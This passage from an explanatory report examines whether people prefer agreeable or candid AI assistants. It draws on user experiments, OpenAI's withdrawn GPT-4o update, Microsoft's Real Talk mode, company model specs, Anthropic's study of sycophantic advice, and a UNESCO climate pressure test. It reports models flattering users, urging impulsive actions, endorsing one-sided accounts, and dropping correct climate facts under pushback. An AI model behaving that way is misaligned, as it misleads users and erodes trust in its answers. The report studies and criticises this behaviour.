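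The incentive was still weak. At most about 15 people had their choice carried out, and it affected only one conversation of a few minutes. People who asked for "a different chatbot" also didn't know what they would get. The choice is stronger evidence than a rating, but it isn't much like deciding which assistant to use every day.

| Outcome | Effect of more sycophancy | Effect of a newer model (GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o) |
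|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, from 1 to 5 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment, from 1 to 5 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Chose to keep the chatbot | −1.5 percentage points | +5.6 percentage points |

People kept their chatbot 65% of the time overall. They kept the more sycophantic version 1.5 percentage points less often, though this could be due to chance, and all these losses are tiny. But the sample was large enough that a noticeable gain from extra sycophancy is very unlikely. The newer model's advantage was more than three times as large, which suggests that an assistant might make up for a less welcome manner by being better at its job.

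### Testing explanations for the clash

These results seem to conflict, since people favoured sycophancy in the first two studies but slightly disliked more of it in the third. Possible reasons include differences in the subject of the conversation, the amount of sycophancy the researchers added, and the alternatives people had.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day week with a chatbot, and another 198 get its feedback on emails they had written. The researchers used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, an "objective" version, a mildly sycophantic one, and a strongly sycophantic one. The objective version was candid and had instructions to stay respectful when it disagreed.

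People found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and trusted it less than the default. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the default. Put next to the other studies, this suggests a pattern:

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Which did people favour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Told to disapprove | Told to approve | More agreeable |
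| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral or challenging | Sycophantic | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Candid | Default | More agreeable |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Mildly or strongly sycophantic | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | More sycophantic | Less agreeable, very slightly |

The amount of sycophancy explains this pattern best. Approval seems to rise as a chatbot moves from opposing users to agreeing with them about as much as a default model does, and then to level off. On one set of questions in Naveed and Fain's tests, the default model agreed with users' stated opinions 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the objective version and 90% for the strongly sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise suggest that existing models may be close to the level of validation users like best.

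The subject probably matters too, but it can't be the whole explanation. Someone describing a painful quarrel may want to feel understood, while someone working out a tax bill mostly wants the right answer. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult the AI on tasks with correct answers than on moral ones. But Naveed and Fain's participants preferred the default version to the candid one even for policy debates and complaint emails, which don't call for much sympathy. In Hall and Hart's experiment on relationship problems, people liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, so the levelling-off seems to occur with personal advice as well.

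The alternatives each study offered limit what it can show. Conlon and Schwardmann did not include a challenging chatbot, so their participants' indifference to extra flattery doesn't mean they would have accepted being challenged. Ibrahim and colleagues did not include an ordinary default chatbot, which some of the 54.6% might have preferred. Cheng and colleagues' participants each saw only one kind of response, so they could not compare it with another.

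A better experiment would give the same people both a personal problem and a decision with money at stake. For each, they would try a default, a candid and a contrarian chatbot, then choose one for a long conversation that they would actually have. If the subject were the main reason for the clash, people would switch to the candid chatbot for the decision involving money. If the amount of agreement mattered more, they would choose the default both times.

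The results so far are discouraging for a contrarian assistant, because it must compete with the ordinary assistant people already have, and even a candid assistant gets lower ratings. Naveed and Fain's objective version gave correct answers 82% of the time when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong one, compared with 60% for the default. People talking about policy or emails could feel the drawbacks of candour at once but had little opportunity to notice this advantage. The quality of their final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

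### Who chooses to be challenged

Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that people who choose a challenging chatbot care more about objectivity than about feeling understood. The results don't show what kind of people make that choice, and the same person may want different things on different days.

Some people go to considerable trouble to make a chatbot disagree with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions among users, about 8% of which concerned custom instructions for making a chatbot less sycophantic. Some users told ChatGPT to identify and challenge problematic ideas. Others asked neutral questions that didn't reveal the answer they hoped for, ignored the flattering parts of replies, or moved to a competitor. One wrote, "I switched to Grok AI and it is doing everything right." These discussions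 show that too much agreement can drive some users away, but they can't show how common any of these responses is, because people who post about sycophancy are unusually bothered by it.

Some users have good reasons to want affirmation. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for health and relationship advice, some participants complained that chatbots were "pandering" or like a "yes man". One worried that a chatbot that never questioned people's behaviour could lead them into danger. But those who valued chatbots' agreeableness often had no comparable support from other people. One participant said that affirming resources about being a trans man were hard to find, and that searching for them could turn up transphobia even within the LGBTQ community. For someone in that position, an assistant that objects by default could feel like more criticism.

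In the three-week experiment, sycophancy did not have significantly different effects on the main outcomes for people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice, so the results give no reason to think that agreement draws in only isolated people. A "challenge me" setting might not reach those who need it most. People who write their own instructions for pushback already suspect that their chatbot agrees too readily, whereas Cheng and colleagues' participants often described a flattering one as fair and honest.

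## What happened when companies changed how much their assistants agree

Microsoft and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have both changed how readily their assistants agree with people. Their products are a useful check on the experiments because users, unlike most paid study participants, are free to leave, and the companies can see how many do. But none of the changes produced a contrarian assistant, each altered several things at once, and the companies have published more explanations than usage figures.

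### Microsoft's Real Talk mode

Microsoft announced Real Talk in October 2025 as an optional conversation style for its AI assistant, Copilot. Microsoft said the style "challenges assumptions with care", and at first offered it only to signed-in adults in the United States. It became available worldwide in January 2026. When the news site Windows Latest asked Copilot to describe the mode, Copilot replied that it would "push back when something doesn't make sense". A chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence, but this one matches Microsoft's, and both describe an assistant that is more candid than contrarian.

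Real Talk was gone by early March 2026. Microsoft told Windows Latest that Real Talk "was always an experiment" and that the company would build what it had learned into Copilot more broadly. It also said the test had given it valuable insights into what people want "when they want more than simple validation", but it didn't share those insights.

On 4 March, a user posted on a Microsoft forum to ask for the mode back. *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot* (Round Cat Rawlins, 2026) praised it for exposing logical flaws and admitting gaps in its knowledge, without the patronizing tone ordinary Copilot often took. The post also quotes another explanation for the withdrawal, from a community expert on the chat platform Discord, that Real Talk was "paused to focus on other priorities". A moderator replied that the forum's staff had no say over the product. Windows Latest's reviewer also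 wanted the mode back.

Microsoft may have withdrawn Real Talk because it cost too much or got in the way of other plans, so the withdrawal doesn't show that users rejected being challenged. Two admirers don't show that it was a success either. Only Microsoft knows how many people tried it and kept using it, and even those figures might support either conclusion. If 2% of Copilot users had tried it and half of them were still using it a month later, Microsoft could fairly have called it a failure because 99% of users weren't using it, or a success because half the people who tried it had stayed.

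Even those figures would cover only people who had chosen to be challenged. To learn how everyone else would react, Microsoft would have had to switch the mode on for a random sample of users and count how many turned it off or stopped using Copilot.

Besides disagreeing with users, Real Talk drew on past conversations, adjusted its writing style and "depth" to the exchange, and let users read its reasoning. Windows Latest's reviewer thought it far better than other assistants for personal conversations, largely because it remembered so much about him. A user like him could miss Real Talk for its memory rather than its objections. Copilot itself had only about 1% of the market on the web, so a small audience for Real Talk might have had little to do with the mode.

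### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also describes it as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

One likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had combined this with several other changes that each looked beneficial on their own. The company believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

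Most of the checks before release looked good, but none of the automated tests OpenAI used for release decisions measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the update to a small share of users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. These users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but the company trusted the user data and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

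In its earlier post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which suggests that people enjoyed the new version at first but would have tired of it. That became less certain in November 2025, when The New York Times reported, citing OpenAI employees, that people in the trial had preferred the new version's answers and had also been more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account doesn't give the length of the trial or the size of any difference, so outsiders can't tell whether the effect would have lasted.

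This result seems to conflict with the experiments in which people got no clear benefit from a chatbot more sycophantic than the default. One explanation is that a test on ChatGPT's users could detect a difference that an experiment with 1,500 people would miss. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and even 0.1% of them is 500,000 people. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent information, so people may have come back for reasons unrelated to flattery.

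An average rating can also hide serious harm. If an update makes 95 conversations in 100 slightly more pleasant but encourages a rash decision in the other five, its average rating will probably rise. Users praised for a rash decision may well click thumbs up too. After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even if the trial data looked good.

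An A/B test of ratings and return visits would undervalue a contrarian assistant that made users' beliefs more accurate but their conversations less pleasant, because it would measure how much users liked the conversations but not how accurate their beliefs became.

### Did people miss agreement or warmth?

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the old model from ChatGPT's menu with little warning. The company reported that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some said they had lost a companion. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users.

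This could look like proof that people won't accept a less agreeable assistant. But warmth and agreement are separate qualities, and GPT-5 seemed to have less of both. Suppose a student asks for feedback on an essay whose main claim rests on a survey of 12 people:

| | Agrees | Disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "You've clearly put a lot of thought into this, and your argument really works." | "You've clearly put a lot of thought into this. But 12 people is too few to support your main claim, so let's look for a bigger survey." |
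| Cold | "The argument is sound." | "The sample is 12 people. The main claim is unsupported." |

A student who is used to the top-left answer may complain after suddenly getting the bottom-right one, but OpenAI couldn't tell from the complaint which change caused it. To find out, OpenAI would have to give some people the top-right answer.

OpenAI's next step came fairly close to this. About a week after the launch, it said it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", and that its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. If complaints then fell, that would suggest people had mostly missed the warmth. OpenAI can check this in its own data, but complaints might also have fallen because they fade with time and because the people who missed GPT-4o most could by then pay to use it.

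When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. It also said that some of those who had asked for it back preferred its conversational style and warmth. The figure suggests that lasting attachment to GPT-4o was uncommon, but it probably understates demand, because free users couldn't choose the model and others had to pick it from a menu. ChatGPT has several hundred million users, so 0.1% is still hundreds of thousands of people.

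Some evidence suggests that the commercial pressure continued. According to the same New York Times report, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October 2025 that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and one of the company's goals was to raise daily use by 5% by the end of the year. A company under that pressure might hesitate to make its assistant more challenging, though the report doesn't show that candour drove people away, because "safer" covers more than disagreement.

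Warmth and agreement are harder to separate in training than in theory. In another 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained several models to sound warmer, and the models made more factual errors and endorsed users' false beliefs more often. Developers who want a warm, candid assistant therefore need to test its accuracy again after changing its tone. The effort may be worthwhile, since Cheng and colleagues' experiment suggested that a disapproving chatbot would lose fewer users if it were friendly.

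### Letting users choose a personality

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, it said that no single default could suit 500 million people and promised a choice of personalities. It introduced four alongside GPT-5: Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. By November 2025 it had expanded and renamed the set, which included Candid and Cynical.

These settings mainly change the assistant's tone rather than how critical it is. OpenAI said that all four original personalities met its standard for avoiding sycophancy, so Listener wasn't supposed to flatter people more than Robot did. Either a cynical or a friendly assistant could confirm a user's correct belief or explain that the user is wrong. Someone who wants opposition has to ask for it in a message or in custom instructions, the standing requests that ChatGPT applies to every conversation.

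Usage data on these settings could help show whether people want to be challenged. OpenAI can see how many people choose Candid or Cynical, how long they keep it, and whether they switch back after an answer they dislike. Data on switching back would be the most informative, because it would distinguish people who only like the idea of criticism from those who still want it after they receive it.

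The share of users who choose Cynical wouldn't show whether people dislike criticism or benefit from it. Many people never change a default setting, and some may choose Cynical because they find sarcasm funny. A useful survey would ask people why they set their assistant to be critical, and compare their answers with what they did after it disagreed with them. The online discussions of custom instructions for reducing sycophancy, described earlier, show only that some people write such instructions.

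### What the companies' policies ask of a model

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, both publish documents about how they want their models to behave. Under both, a model should correct a user who is wrong about a fact. If the user is making a choice that seems unwise, the model may raise its concerns but should leave the decision to them.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty and human agency matter most here. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about, and supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability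 to understand, choose and act for themselves.

These values can conflict when a user wants to do something foolish. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about someone who might regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the person reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz says more bluntly that the AI should warn people when they are being idiots and then let them go ahead.

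The previous edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, from February 2025, had a rule against sycophancy. Mowshowitz's earlier review of that edition, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it among the rules that users can override. The edition compared a good critic to a firm sounding board, not "a sponge that doles out praise". It also said that a model shouldn't change its position on a factual question just to agree with the user. Mowshowitz judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and practice.

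OpenAI has also treated warmth as a separate matter. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, describes a warm and empathetic manner as part of an adaptable default style. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the October 2026 revision drops most of the style rules. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted guidance, such as "love humanity", was about more than style.

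Anthropic's current constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and should tell people things they may not want to hear instead of offering empty validation. It rules out flattery and even white lies. It also says Claude should respect people's right to reach their own conclusions and be wary of promoting its own views.

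Neither policy supports an assistant that disagrees by default. Under either document, it would be dishonest for an assistant to argue against a correct statement as if that were its own view. The constitution does allow an assistant to play devil's advocate when the user asks for it, because arguing an assigned side isn't a sincere claim. Users can also ask for blunt or harsh feedback.

Both documents leave to judgment how strong the evidence must be before a model interrupts a user who hasn't asked for its opinion, and how often it should repeat an objection. A company could therefore follow either policy with an assistant that disagrees rarely or often. The policies also describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do.

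### Advice from Claude when users push back

A candid assistant has to keep disagreeing after the user objects, because that is when its disagreement matters. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined this in a random sample of a million real conversations from March and April 2026. The researchers kept about 639,000 from different users and found roughly 38,000 in which someone wanted advice about their own life. A Claude model then judged whether the advice was sycophantic, partly by checking whether Claude kept its position when challenged and gave praise only where it was due.

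It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In typical failures, the assistant agreed that a partner was "definitely gaslighting" the user after hearing only one side, or read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because the user wanted to see it.

Sycophancy occurred in 18% of conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. Users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas, which Anthropic gives as one reason relationship advice was more often sycophantic. But if pushback raises the rate of sycophancy by nine percentage points, six more conversations with pushback in every hundred would add only about half a point to the rate, a small part of the 16-point gap between relationships and the overall average. In relationship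 conversations, users' one-sided accounts may contribute more to sycophancy than their objections do.

The 18% figure also doesn't prove that pushback caused the sycophancy. People may push back more in emotional conversations, where Claude already tends to reassure them. Some will have objected because Claude had misunderstood them, so it was right to change its answer, and the automatic judge may not always have distinguished these corrections from sycophancy.

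Anthropic used its findings to train two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It wrote made-up relationship problems in which users criticized Claude's answer or gave a lot of one-sided detail. The model produced two responses to each problem, and another copy of Claude graded how well the responses followed Claude's constitution.

To test the result, the researchers took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic and had the new models continue them as if they had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written. On relationship advice, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their texts seemed anxious and clingy. An older model changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said the texts weren't clingy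 but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

The new models also improved on subjects other than relationships. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training, because many other things changed between versions. It also acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind. Anthropic doesn't say in its post whether people were less satisfied with the firmer models or used them less. It could compare usage records between versions, but a new model's other improvements would make the results hard to interpret.

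### Climate facts under pressure

A test with known answers shows more clearly whether models abandon the truth. UNESCO and University College London published one in November 2026, in a report on whether people can trust AI about the climate. According to Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, the researchers tested up to 33 leading models on nine datasets and 656 questions about climate policy. The best models got 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions right.

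*AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) describes a pressure test in which researchers told 15 models that their correct answers were wrong. The researchers began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, then presented made-up evidence. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some endorsed false claims, such as that carbon dioxide isn't the main driver of climate change.

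In the report, about eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all the answers models gave. Suppose a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right and loses 33 of those answers under pressure. It would lose about 26 at the first objection and still keep the other 64 at that point. That is a serious weakness, but not a total collapse. *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) makes this sound closer to a total collapse by reporting that every model gave up on providing correct answers after repeated prompting.

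Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, points out that the report names only two of the 15 models in this test and gives no separate scores, so it is also unclear which models the result applies to. Illingworth then tried three false climate claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, using the same kinds of pressure. None of the three changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini kept saying that the claims were false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, usually after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

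This test is too small to overturn the larger one, and a model that stops calling a claim false hasn't necessarily endorsed it. But the contrast suggests that firmness varies a lot between models, so an average across 15 mostly unnamed ones is a poor guide to any particular assistant. Instructions also matter. In Naveed and Fain's tests, a candid version of one model kept its correct answers far more often than the default version did.

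Firmness is useful only if the model is right. The UNESCO researchers also gave models a scientific claim with some evidence and asked whether the evidence supported or contradicted the claim. The best models were right only 71% to 77% of the time, according to Global Issues. A candid assistant has to make this kind of judgment before every objection. If it were wrong a quarter of the time and never gave way, it would keep defending its mistakes.

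The pressure test can't detect that problem because the researchers challenged only correct answers, so a model that ignored every objection would have got a perfect score. A fairer test would also challenge wrong answers with real evidence and reward models for correcting them. Suppose a model starts with 75 of 100 answers right. If it never changes an answer, it will finish with 75, however good the user's evidence is. If it gives in to every objection, it will finish with at most 25. Only a model that can tell good evidence from mere insistence will finish above 75.
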